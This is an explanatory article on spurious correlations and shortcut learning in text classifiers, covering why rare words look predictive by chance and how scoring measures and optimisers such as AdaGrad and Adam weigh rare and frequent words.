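# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in language models: the role of rare words

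## What shortcuts and spurious correlations are

A sentiment classifier predicts whether the writer of a text, such as a film review, has a positive or negative opinion. Developers commonly build one by training a language model on reviews already labelled positive or negative. If nearly all the training reviews that mention the director Christopher Nolan happen to be positive, the model can learn to treat "Nolan" as a sign of a positive opinion, and it will then misjudge a review that calls a Nolan film boring. The link between the name and the label is a spurious correlation, which means that it holds in the training data but not in the task itself. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when the trained model uses it to make predictions.

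### From a training review to a wrong prediction

The example comes from *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024), which points out that reviews of films by famous directors tend to be full of praise. The explanation that follows uses several technical terms. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust. The label is the correct answer that comes with a training text. The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels, and the gradient gives, for each adjustable number in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large general corpus (its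 pretraining) and trains it further on a smaller dataset for one task.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a much simpler classifier, of the kind Wang and Culotta (2020) use to illustrate the problem in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. It has one weight per word. It adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a score s, and the predicted probability that the review is positive is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Take four training reviews: "a superb Nolan film" and "a stunning Nolan film", both positive, and "a horrible film" and "a dull film", both negative. All weights start at zero, so every review gets a probability of 0.5. In a training step of size 1, each review changes the weight of every word in it by the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) minus the predicted probability. A positive review therefore adds 0.5 to the weight of each of its words, and a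 negative review subtracts 0.5. The changes to "a" and "film" cancel. "Superb" and "stunning" end at 0.5, "horrible" and "dull" at −0.5, and "Nolan", which occurs in both positive reviews, at 1.

The classifier then receives the review "a lacklustre Nolan film". It has no weight for "lacklustre", so the score is 1 and the probability of a positive verdict is 0.73. Further training on the same four reviews does not correct the mistake, because none of them is a negative review that mentions Nolan.

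Fine-tuned language models do something similar with their representations of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines the word "spielberg" in SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences in which 92% of the word's occurrences have a positive label. Before fine-tuning, the words with the closest representations to "spielberg" were mostly other surnames and look-alikes, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterwards, they included words of praise such as "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable".

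Shortcuts lead to wrong predictions, although it can be hard to attribute a single error to one word. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller but adds that "this time he just didn't do it for me". The model predicted "positive", and they attribute the error to Spielberg's name, but the word "great" might also explain it. Their tests replacing words with near-synonyms provide better evidence. In a complaint about a product for keeping bread fresh, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

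### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. The held-back reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, so Nolan is just as popular in them, and a model that relies on his name scores higher on the test. Wang and Culotta found that in such a classifier "seagal", from the name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, counted more towards a negative verdict than "failure" did.

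An out-of-distribution test uses data in which the correlations of the training data do not hold. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a difference between training and test data in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of texts and labels, which an ordinary test assumes is the same. Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained model, on them. It reached 95.7% accuracy on test reviews with the same bias, but only 53.3%, close to chance, on reviews that contained one of the two words and came from the unfiltered data. The same model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on this second test. A word that appears with only one label is an extreme case,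 but the model still came to associate "book" with praise and "movie" with complaint when Chew and colleagues lowered the bias to 90% and 80%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails on out-of-distribution data. They distinguish this from overfitting, where the rule fits the training data but already fails on new data from the same source. This distinction is hard to apply to rare words. Suppose two reviews out of thousands mention an obscure actor and both happen to be favourable. The link may disappear in the next batch of reviews from the same website, in which case relying on it is overfitting. If critics really do favour the actor, the link will survive an ordinary test, and relying on it counts as a shortcut. In either case the link is a spurious correlation,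 because it holds in the training data but not in the task, and two reviews are too few to show which case applies.

### Irrelevant features and needed ones

A director's name has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, but other suspect features are relevant to the label, and a model that ignored them would fail. The standard example is negation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Models trained for this task tend to predict "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears. Yet if the premise is that a price differential compounds over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, nobody can give the right answer with the "not" blanked out.

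Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the difference exact with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity starts from a text that has the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else stood in the feature's place.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from a text that has neither. It is the probability that putting the feature in would produce the label.

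They average both over contexts and define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. By this definition, "Nolan" and "not" are both spurious, because neither is enough to determine the label. However, "Nolan" scores low on necessity, while "not" scores high. The categories are not strict, since context can make a name matter. For example, if a review says a film is on par with *Titanic*, the title is what makes the comparison positive.

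The two kinds also correlate with the label for different reasons. A name goes with praise because something outside the text, such as a director's reputation, influences both what reviewers write about and how they judge it. A negation word affects the label directly. Often both reasons apply. For example, people paid to write contradictions for inference datasets tend to add a negation, which makes the correlation between negation and contradiction stronger than the meaning of negation alone would make it.

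Features that are irrelevant to the label need different tests from features that are needed to predict it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Swapping one director for another is an invariance test. Deleting "not" is a sensitivity test, which a model fails if its prediction stays the same. Joshi and colleagues found that the two kinds of feature also differ inside models. Erasing a planted, meaningless "!!" from a model's internal representations barely changed its accuracy on the task, but erasing the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a needed feature, sharply reduced it.

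This complicates any comparison between rare and frequent words. Names are often rare in a given dataset, while "not" is among the most common words in English, so an experiment that compares names with "not" varies both the kind of feature and its frequency.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

"Excellent" and "Nolan" both correlate with praise, but most people would call only the correlation with "Nolan" spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that the two correlations do not differ in principle. Understanding language, they argue, means combining words, and "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically, so the word alone should give no information about the label. They define a competency problem as a task in which p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given that feature xᵢ is present, is the same for every label (one half when there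 are two). They count every departure from this as spurious and provide a statistical test for finding departures.

They use a simple model of human bias to explain where departures come from. Someone draws texts from a balanced source but discards each negative text containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining texts that contain "amazing", a share of 1/(2 − r) is positive. If r is one half, that share is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it.

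Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar in which every sentence has three parts: a subject (the pizza or the sushi), a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase. In his causal model, the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the subject has no effect. Pizza-positive and sushi-negative sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, while pizza-negative and sushi-positive sentences each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" predicts the label, although swapping it for "sushi" would never change a sentence's label. This is the classical spurious correlation, and it is fragile because a different group of diners could easily have a different α.

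The reverse can also happen, where a word affects the label without being informative about it. Suppose half the positive sentences are of the type "is great" and half of the type "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "is disappointing" and "isn't great". Each verb and each adjective now occurs equally often with both labels, so Gardner and colleagues' condition holds, but changing either the verb or the adjective flips the sentiment. Eisenstein also notes that even in this tiny grammar, the condition holds only if α is exactly zero and negation is exactly as common as its absence in both classes. Since nearly every word in real text will fail the condition, he concludes that identifying the correlations likely to do harm requires knowledge of the task.

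The argument also applies to combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing the pairs leaves the same problem with triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words contains nothing for a model to learn.

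Much of the disagreement seems to be about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but they object to treating the accuracy this gives as evidence of understanding. Their criterion also has the practical advantage that anyone can compute it from the data, while Eisenstein's requires a judgement about what would happen if a word were different. Eisenstein's causal view looks more useful, though, for predicting which classifiers will fail on new text. It also makes sense of the term "genuine word" for a word like "excellent", whose meaning bears on the label, while "Nolan" is spurious on either view.

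### The claim about rare words

None of these definitions involves word frequency. Java and colleagues add it when presenting RegText, a method for altering text so that models learn little from it. They give the clearest statement of the claim that low-frequency words dominate what a model learns, arguing that these words affect the gradients more than common ones do. Du and colleagues report nearly the opposite in their review of the field. They write that models concentrate on the head of the word distribution, the small set of very common words, and learn the long tail of rare ones poorly.

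Some of the conflict may come from different uses of "low-frequency". The term can mean rare in the pretraining corpus, in which case the model starts fine-tuning with a poorly formed embedding for the word. It can mean rare in the fine-tuning set, as with "Nolan", which is presumably common on the web but appears in only a small fraction of reviews. It can also mean rare in the dataset before someone altered it. RegText selects words that are rare in the original data and then inserts them throughout, using a single word per class for film reviews and for news articles. By the time training starts, such a word is one of the most frequent in the dataset, so its effect is weak evidence about words that stay rare.

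"Dominate" is just as vague. It may mean that a rare word gets the largest weight per occurrence. Wang and colleagues found very high importance scores for some words that appeared only a few times, but they regarded these as accidents and lowered the scores of rare words, whereas the RegText ranking lowers those of frequent words. "Dominate" may also mean that the model learns rare words first, though that early advantage need not last. Or it may mean that rare words explain most of the model's predictions, which is a much stricter condition. A word found in 10 reviews out of 25,000 can affect at most 0.04% of the predictions on similar data, however large its weight. Together, rare words could still matter a great deal, because a long review will usually contain several.

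In the four-review example, each occurrence of a word moved its weight by the same 0.5, and "Nolan" ended with a higher weight than "superb" because it occurred twice. Any advantage for rare words must come from something the example leaves out, such as chance patterns in small counts or an optimiser that rescales its steps.

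## Why rare words look predictive by chance

A word that occurs in very few texts can easily appear only in texts with the same label, even if it has nothing to do with that label. Most of the distinct words in a dataset are rare, so this happens to many of them.

Under Zipf's law, if the most common word occurs C times, the word at rank r in a frequency list occurs about C/r times. The words that occur exactly n times therefore fill the ranks from about C/(n + 1) to C/n, and they make up about 1/(n(n + 1)) of all distinct words. This means that about half of the distinct words occur once, a sixth occur twice, and five sixths occur five times or fewer.

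Real datasets follow the law only approximately, but dictionary makers encountered its effects long ago. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, judged that a million-word corpus gave reliable evidence for only some uses of about 4,000 dictionary entries. A standard dictionary has about twenty times as many entries.

### How often chance makes a word pure

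The purity of a word is the share of its occurrences that carry its most common label. If each review in a dataset is equally likely to be positive or negative, a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs in n reviews has purity 1 with probability 2^(1−n). The first review can have either label, and each of the other n − 1 has a one in two chance of matching it.

A word that is unrelated to the label and appears in only one review will always look perfectly predictive. The chance is 50% for a word in two reviews and 6.25% for a word in five, so a dataset with 8,000 unrelated words in five reviews each will contain about 500 that look perfectly predictive, roughly 250 for each label. If the same words each appeared in ten reviews, about 16 would look perfectly predictive, and at twenty reviews there would almost certainly be none.

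Weaker patterns are even easier to get by chance. A word that appears in five reviews and is unrelated to the label has a 37.5% chance of a purity of at least 80%, while for one in 50 reviews the chance is about 1 in 42,000. *No More Distractions* (2024), which proposes a way to reduce such patterns in training data, uses the share of a word's most common label to find suspicious words. According to the paper, this share should be close to 1 divided by the number of labels when there is no spurious correlation. This is reasonable for frequent words, but unrelated words in five reviews have an average purity of 69%, and a word that occurs once always has a purity of 100%.

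The formula assumes that the reviews are independent, but often they aren't. Five reviews that mention the same minor character are probably about the same film, and if the film is good, all five are likely to be positive. Pure words will then be more common than 2^(1−n) predicts. Counting occurrences instead of reviews causes a similar problem, because a critic who writes "Nolan" five times in one review has supplied only one label.

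Some rare words are pure because of what they mean. Suppose the dataset also has 200 words, such as unusual words of praise, that occur in five reviews each and whose meaning settles the label. A list of all the pure words at that frequency would then have about 700 entries. About 500 of them would be there by chance, and no one could tell which from the counts alone.

### One table, three rankings

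Researchers have several scores that combine a word's purity with its frequency in different ways. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent. Local mutual information (LMI), which researchers have also used to study the language model BERT, is PMI multiplied by the probability of the word-label pair. The third score is the z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues use to find departures from their ideal of uninformative words:

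z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label in question, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ under that assumption, so z is how many standard deviations p̂ is from p₀.

The table below gives the three scores for three words, using invented counts from 10,000 reviews in which positive and negative labels are equally likely. PMI is in bits, so the logarithm has base 2.

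| Word | Reviews with the word | Positive among them | PMI | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | 5 | 5 (100%) | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 2.2 |
| excellent | 400 | 340 (85%) | 0.77 | 0.026 | 14.0 |
| movie | 6,000 | 3,060 (51%) | 0.03 | 0.0087 | 1.5 |

PMI ranks "Nolan" first. For "excellent", PMI is log₂(0.85/0.5), which does not depend on the count of 400. With two balanced labels, PMI cannot exceed 1 bit, and every word that appears with only one label reaches that maximum. "Nolan" therefore ties with all 500 words that were pure by chance in the previous example and with every word that occurs only once.

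LMI ranks "excellent" first and "Nolan" last. "Movie" ranks far ahead of "Nolan" because its pairing with a positive label makes up 30.6% of the dataset, against 0.05% for "Nolan". Yet only 51% of the reviews containing "movie" are positive, which is barely different from an even split. Chance alone typically moves the number of positive reviews among 6,000 by about 39 in either direction, so an excess of 60 is unremarkable.

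The z-statistic also ranks "excellent" first, but it ranks "movie" last. With balanced labels, the formula simplifies to z = (2p̂ − 1)√n. If a word's share of positive reviews stays the same while its count rises a hundredfold, its PMI does not change, its z rises tenfold and its LMI rises a hundredfold. This explains all the disagreements in the table. PMI measures how one-sided a word is in the sample, LMI comes closer to measuring how much of the dataset the association covers, and z measures how hard the association is to explain by chance.

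Many researchers treat a z above about 2 as significant, but that threshold is meant for a single test, so a z of 2.2 for "Nolan" is weaker evidence when thousands of words are tested. Among 8,000 unrelated words with five reviews each, about 250 will have exactly the same score for the positive label. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of words tested. The formula for z also slightly overstates the significance of rare words, because it relies on a normal approximation that Gardner and colleagues note is valid for large n. The exact probability that five unrelated reviews are all positive is 1/32, or 3.1%, while the normal curve gives 1.3%.

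### What the test finds in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset with three labels. They tested 28,000 vocabulary items at a 1% error rate with the Bonferroni correction. At that threshold, even a word that always appears with the same label must occur about 13 times to pass. Under Zipf's law, most words in a vocabulary are rarer than that, so the test excludes them.

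A very large number of words passed anyway. Some were extreme, such as "nobody", which goes with the contradiction label 99% of the time according to *No More Distractions*. But many of the highest scores belonged to very frequent words that are only slightly associated with one label. "For" and "to" had the two highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. A ranking by PMI would put such words far down the list. Earlier researchers who used PMI also had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs, because a strict ranking would have returned words that occur once.

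More data tends to remove chance associations, because an unrelated word that appeared with only one label in five reviews is unlikely to do so in fifty. Associations that come from bias in how people wrote the texts remain and become easier to detect. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random 24% of the SNLI training set, far fewer words had a detectable association with a label than in the full set. However, a larger dataset also brings in new rare words. Under Zipf's law, about half of the vocabulary occurs only once whatever the dataset's size, so there are always some words that appear with only one label by chance.

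An association can pass the test without being spurious in the ordinary sense. Gardner and colleagues also examined the grammatical task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb (as in "ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). Many verb-preposition combinations scored near or above the threshold. One of the strongest was "have" with "of", but the researchers do not regard it as an artefact, because in modern English "of" almost never attaches to "have".

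A rare word that fails the significance test may still be harmful. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a commonsense knowledge benchmark, reports 83 significant words in a vocabulary of 3,852, after excluding words with fewer than 20 occurrences as not statistically significant. It reasonably concludes that the benchmark has few artefacts of the kind the test can find. But a word that occurs five times could be strongly biased without reaching the threshold, and there may be many such words.

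### Log-odds, PMI and the correction by a prior

Political scientists met the same problem when looking for words that distinguish one party's speeches from another's. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared scoring methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. They reduced words to their stems, so "baby" and "babies" both counted as "babi".

One common method is the log-odds ratio. The odds of a word are its share of a party's words divided by the share of all other words, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two parties' odds. A word that only one party uses gets an infinite score. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number such as 0.5 to every count, but obscure words still ranked highest, including the stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". Even without the logarithm, Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times Democrats'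 odds, compared with only 5.4 times for "babi".

For example, suppose 5,000 of the invented film reviews are positive and 5,000 are negative. If we add 0.5 to each word's counts of positive and negative reviews, the log-odds ratio (using natural logarithms) is 2.40 for "Nolan" and 1.79 for "excellent". The score for "Nolan" depends heavily on the added 0.5 because no negative review contains the word. A single negative review containing "Nolan" would lower its score to 1.30.

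Excluding words below a minimum frequency does not solve this. Monroe and colleagues point out that the highest scores then go to words just above the cut-off, wherever it lies. Their example is a published list of baby names typical of highly educated parents, limited to names used at least ten times. They suspect that most of the names on the list were used not many more than ten times.

Dividing each score by its standard error does move obscure words down the ranking. The standard error is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the word's adjusted counts in the two groups. For "Nolan" this is √(1/5.5 + 1/0.5), or 1.48, and for "excellent" it is 0.14. The resulting scores are 1.6 for "Nolan" and 12.8 for "excellent", the same order as under Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic. In the Senate speeches, the top words now reflected what the parties were arguing about. Republicans talked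 about babies and the details of a medical procedure, while Democrats talked about women and their right to choose.

A prior can also reduce the high scores that rare words get by chance. Here it amounts to adding imaginary occurrences to the real ones, and the added 0.5 is a very weak prior. Adding 10 to each count instead lowers the log-odds ratio of "Nolan" from 2.40 to 0.41, but that of "excellent" only from 1.79 to 1.67. This is because the twenty imaginary reviews added for each word outnumber the five real ones containing "Nolan" but are few compared with the 400 containing "excellent".

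Monroe and colleagues recommend two more refined priors. The first adds imaginary occurrences of each word in proportion to how common it is in Senate speeches on all topics, and they use it with the standard error. The standard error had already dealt with most of the obscure words, so the main visible gain was among common ones. "The", "of" and "not" dropped out of the Republican top twenty, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" came in. The second, a Laplace prior, sets the difference between the parties to exactly zero for most words, leaving a difference only where the data strongly support one. It needs no division by the standard error. When they applied it to speeches congratulating sports teams, where no party difference is likely, it left very few words, all with small scores.

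Some obscure words are predictive for a real reason, however. "Bankruptcy" was associated with Democrats in the abortion speeches because a Democratic senator, Charles Schumer, had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. Even so, the association reveals little about the parties' general positions on abortion.

Church and Hanks introduced PMI, under the name "association ratio", as a measure of which words go together, and warned that it becomes unstable when counts are very small. They ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, a threshold they called simple but arbitrary. A separate table of objects of the verb "drink" includes rarer pairs. In it, "martinis" comes first with a PMI of 12.6 bits from three occurrences, while "water" has 7.2 bits from 43. Martinis are a reasonable entry, since people do drink them, but three occurrences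 are weak evidence for the highest score.

Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures of Word Similarity*, trace PMI's bias toward rare words to its denominator, the product of the two words' separate probabilities, which is tiny when the words are rare. If two words occur only together, their PMI is −log p, where p is the probability of each word, so the score keeps rising as they become rarer. The bias is less severe between words and labels because a label in a balanced two-label dataset has a fixed probability of one half, which limits PMI to 1 bit. A rare word can still reach that limit more easily than a frequent one.

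Corrections for PMI's preference for rare words can favour common words too much. In Role and Nadif's data, the words with the highest PMI for "football" were "midfielder", "midfielders" and "cornerbacks". PMI³, a variant that cubes the probability of the two words occurring together and so favours frequent pairs, ranked "league", "clubs" and "england" highest. Role and Nadif warn that weighting PMI by the joint probability, as LMI does, can also bring overly general words to the top, as happened with "movie" in the table above. The RegText ranking does the opposite and reinforces PMI's preference for rare words.

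### From chance counts to a classifier's errors

A researcher computes the scores described so far, but a naive Bayes classifier uses almost the same scores to make its predictions. It estimates how probable each word is in positive texts and in negative texts, and uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two as the word's weight. It then adds up the weights of a text's words, like the classifier in the four-review example. Chance differences in the word counts therefore directly affect the model's weights.

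Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, use this to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a classifier gets them wrong although the meaning is the same. If "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews and "certainly" does not, swapping one for the other pushes a review towards a positive verdict. They derive how many such words to expect, under these assumptions:

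- Each text is equally likely to have either label, and its words are independent draws from a fixed distribution for that label.
- V of the words are uninformative, meaning that each has the same probability under both labels, and this probability is at most p.
- A word counts as spurious if its weight towards the positive label is greater than a threshold γ.

The expected number of spurious words is then at least V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1), D is the total number of words in the dataset, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

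The proof starts from a word's count in each class, which follows a binomial distribution. When the counts are large enough, the logarithm of the estimated probability is approximately normal. An uninformative word's weight is the difference between two such logarithms, so its mean is zero. If each class contains D/2 words, the weight's variance is (4/D)(1/p − 1) for a word of probability p, which is larger for rarer words. Kuleshov and colleagues replace this variance with the smaller σ², which lacks the factor of 4. Their result is therefore a cautious lower bound on the expected number, although the main text of their paper presents it as the expected number itself.

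Suppose a dataset of a million words has 10,000 uninformative words in its vocabulary, each with a probability of one in 100,000, so that each is expected to occur about ten times. If a word counts as spurious when it looks more than twice as likely in positive texts, γ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The bound then gives at least 140 spurious words, and the variance with the factor of 4 gives nearly 1,400. If each word were expected to occur 100 times, the 1,400 would drop to about three.

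These errors can add up within a text. In the example with ten occurrences per word, the chance weight of an uninformative word has a standard deviation of about 0.63. If a review contains twenty such words and their errors are independent, their total weight has a standard deviation of 2.8, which is more than the weight of 1.7 that Naive Bayes would give "excellent" from the counts in the table.

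The approximation is worst for the rarest words. A word that occurs only three times is often absent from one of the classes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Naive Bayes therefore needs smoothing, which adds small numbers to the counts, as in the log-odds ratio. The amount of smoothing largely determines the weights of very rare words.

Extending the result to neural networks also requires assuming that inserting a spurious word raises the score of the wrong class by at least γ. This is true by construction for Naive Bayes, but Kuleshov and colleagues assume it for neural networks, citing their experiments as support. In these experiments, an algorithm replaced words with near-synonyms, choosing the replacements that most changed the model's output. On Yelp reviews, changing about a tenth of the words reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, from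 94.7% to 33.2%. Random changes reduced it only to 94.5%.

This shows that the networks were fragile, but the experiments didn't test whether the replacement words had matched a label by chance in training. The most relevant result is probably that reviews altered to fool Naive Bayes also lowered the LSTM's accuracy, to 80.8%. Naive Bayes uses only word counts, so the two models must have shared some word-level associations, though these could reflect real differences in how positive near-synonyms are.

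A successful attack is weak evidence that rare, accidentally pure features made a model vulnerable. In an experiment on genes, a Naive Bayes model had only 256 features, one for each string of four nucleotides, and 100,000 training sequences. Every feature must have been so frequent that chance correlations were negligible, yet an attack cut the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7%.

Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned models more directly by giving them single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. When ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, was fine-tuned on SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2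 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that a single word is an unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. They also excluded words that occurred fewer than 20 times, so the test supports the view that models learn associations with fairly frequent words but provides no evidence about words like "Nolan".

Chance is enough to explain why so many rare words look predictive in a list of scores, and why Naive Bayes relies on them. A fine-tuned language model may not rely on them, because it has no separate weight that must match the ratio of a word's counts. If "superb" and "stunning" already account for the labels of the five reviews that mention Nolan, training may barely change how the model represents his name.

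## How training weighs rare and frequent words

Naive Bayes computes each word's weight directly from the counts. Gradient descent adjusts weights in many small steps, so a word's frequency also affects how quickly its weight grows. Plain gradient descent learns frequent words first, though a rare word can end up with a very large weight if training continues long enough. The optimisers normally used for language models reduce the rare word's disadvantage but do not remove it.

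### The gradient for one word

The classifier in the four-review example is a bag-of-words logistic classifier. We can write its score as s = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of word j and xⱼ is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 otherwise. With the predicted probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and the label y (1 or 0) as before, the usual loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Because dp/ds = p(1 − p), the derivative of the loss with respect to the score simplifies to p − y, and the chain rule gives ∂L/∂wⱼ = (p − y)xⱼ. This gradient is p − y for every word in the review and zero for every other word. A rare word and a common word in the same review therefore have the same gradient.

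A word's frequency matters when we sum the gradients over all reviews. The total for word j is the sum of the predicted probabilities for the reviews containing it, minus the number of those reviews that are positive. At the start, all weights are zero and every prediction is one half, so if n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative reviews contain the word, the total is −(n⁺ − n⁻)/2. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the initial push on the weight is half the difference between the positive and negative counts. For the invented reviews of the previous section, this is 2.5 for "Nolan" (five reviews, all positive), 140 for "excellent" (340 of 400 positive) and 60 for "movie" (3,060 of 6,000 positive).

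The weight of "excellent" therefore starts to grow 56 times as fast as that of "Nolan". Even "movie", which is almost useless for predicting sentiment, starts 24 times as fast as "Nolan". LMI ranked the three words in the same order because it is mathematically related to the initial push. When a word leans only slightly towards one label, its LMI in bits is approximately the initial push divided by N ln 2, where N is the number of reviews. For "movie" this gives 60/6,931, or 0.0087, which matches its LMI.

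Dividing the push by the number of reviews containing the word reverses the order of "Nolan" and "excellent". The push per review is 0.5 for "Nolan", 0.35 for "excellent" and 0.01 for "movie". Rare words tend to have a stronger effect on the gradient per review because more of them are pure. But a pure word that occurred in 400 reviews would also have a push of 0.5 per review, for a total of 200.

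### Large weights late in training

A word's weight stops changing when the predicted probabilities of the reviews containing it add up to the number of those reviews that are positive. In a classifier with only one word, all these reviews get the same predicted probability, so it must equal n⁺/n, where n is the word's total count. The weight that gives this probability is ln(n⁺/n⁻), which is ln(340/60) = 1.73 for "excellent" and 0.04 for "movie". Like PMI, this final weight depends only on the share of positive reviews, not on the count itself.

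For "Nolan" the predicted probability would have to be exactly 1, which no finite weight can achieve. Every step raises the weight a little further, although the push, 5/(1 + e^w), shrinks as the weight w grows. If the steps are small, we can solve for the weight after T steps of size η on the average gradient of the 10,000 reviews:

w + e^w = 1 + 5ηT/10,000.

With a step size of 1, "excellent" reaches 90% of its final weight after about 370 steps, when the weight of "Nolan" is only 0.09. "Nolan" overtakes "excellent" after about 12,800 steps and has a weight of 3.85 at step 100,000. After that, its weight grows by about 0.7 each time the training time doubles. A different small step size would change these step counts, but "Nolan" would still take about 35 times as long to overtake "excellent" as "excellent" takes to reach 90% of its final weight.

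Rare words can thus have the largest weights late in training without being learned first. Someone who inspects only the finished classifier could easily get the order wrong, because its largest weights may belong mostly to rare, pure words that barely affected its predictions for most of training.

Regularisation prevents the unlimited growth by penalising large weights. A common form adds (λ/2)w² to the total loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the weight of "Nolan" settles at 1.18, while that of "excellent" falls only from 1.73 to 1.70. A weaker penalty may not be enough. With λ = 0.1, "Nolan" settles at 2.82, well above "excellent". The penalty acts much like the imaginary occurrences that Monroe and colleagues added to their word counts. Stopping training early also keeps the weights of rare words small.

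A real classifier fits thousands of words at once, so the push on a word depends on how well the rest of the review already predicts the label. If words such as "superb" and "stunning" have raised the predicted probability of the five Nolan reviews to 0.95, the push on "Nolan" is 0.25 instead of 2.5. A classifier with more words than reviews can also usually fit its training set perfectly. The weights then have no finite best values, so the size of every weight, including that of "excellent", depends on the penalty and on when training stops.

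### Optimisers that enlarge the steps of rare words

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights. An adaptive optimiser takes smaller steps for weights with larger past gradients, so a rare word's weights, whose past gradients are mostly zero, get larger steps. *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) introduced AdaGrad, the first widely used method of this kind, to help find "very predictive but rarely seen features".

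AdaGrad keeps a running sum of squared gradients for each weight and divides each new gradient by the square root of that sum. On a word's first appearance, the sum contains only the current gradient, so the weight moves by the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If all the word's gradients are equal, its k-th appearance moves the weight by η/√k. The weight of a word that appears five times then moves by 3.2η in total, and that of a word that appears 400 times moves by 39η. The frequent word's weight moves 12 times as far as the rare word's, compared with 80 times as far under plain gradient descent. But AdaGrad gives larger steps to every rare word, including the hundreds that appear with only one label by chance.

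Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, replaces the running sum with averages that fade over time. For each weight it keeps m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. At each step with gradient g it updates them and the weight w as follows:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. The average of the gradients therefore fades within tens of steps, while the average of their squares takes thousands of steps to fade.

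Consider a word that has been absent for so long that m and v are practically zero, and that then appears once with gradient g. After k further steps without it, m is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × g and v is 0.001 × 0.999ᵏ × g². When we divide m by the square root of v, the size of g cancels out and only its sign remains. The weight moves by 3.16η on the step where the word appears, and each later movement is 0.90045 times the one before. The sum of this series is

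3.16η/(1 − 0.90045) ≈ 32η.

One isolated appearance of a word moves its weight by about 32 times the learning rate, however small the gradient was. More than half of this movement happens within seven steps. By comparison, a word that appears in every batch with the same gradient moves its weight by one times the learning rate per step.

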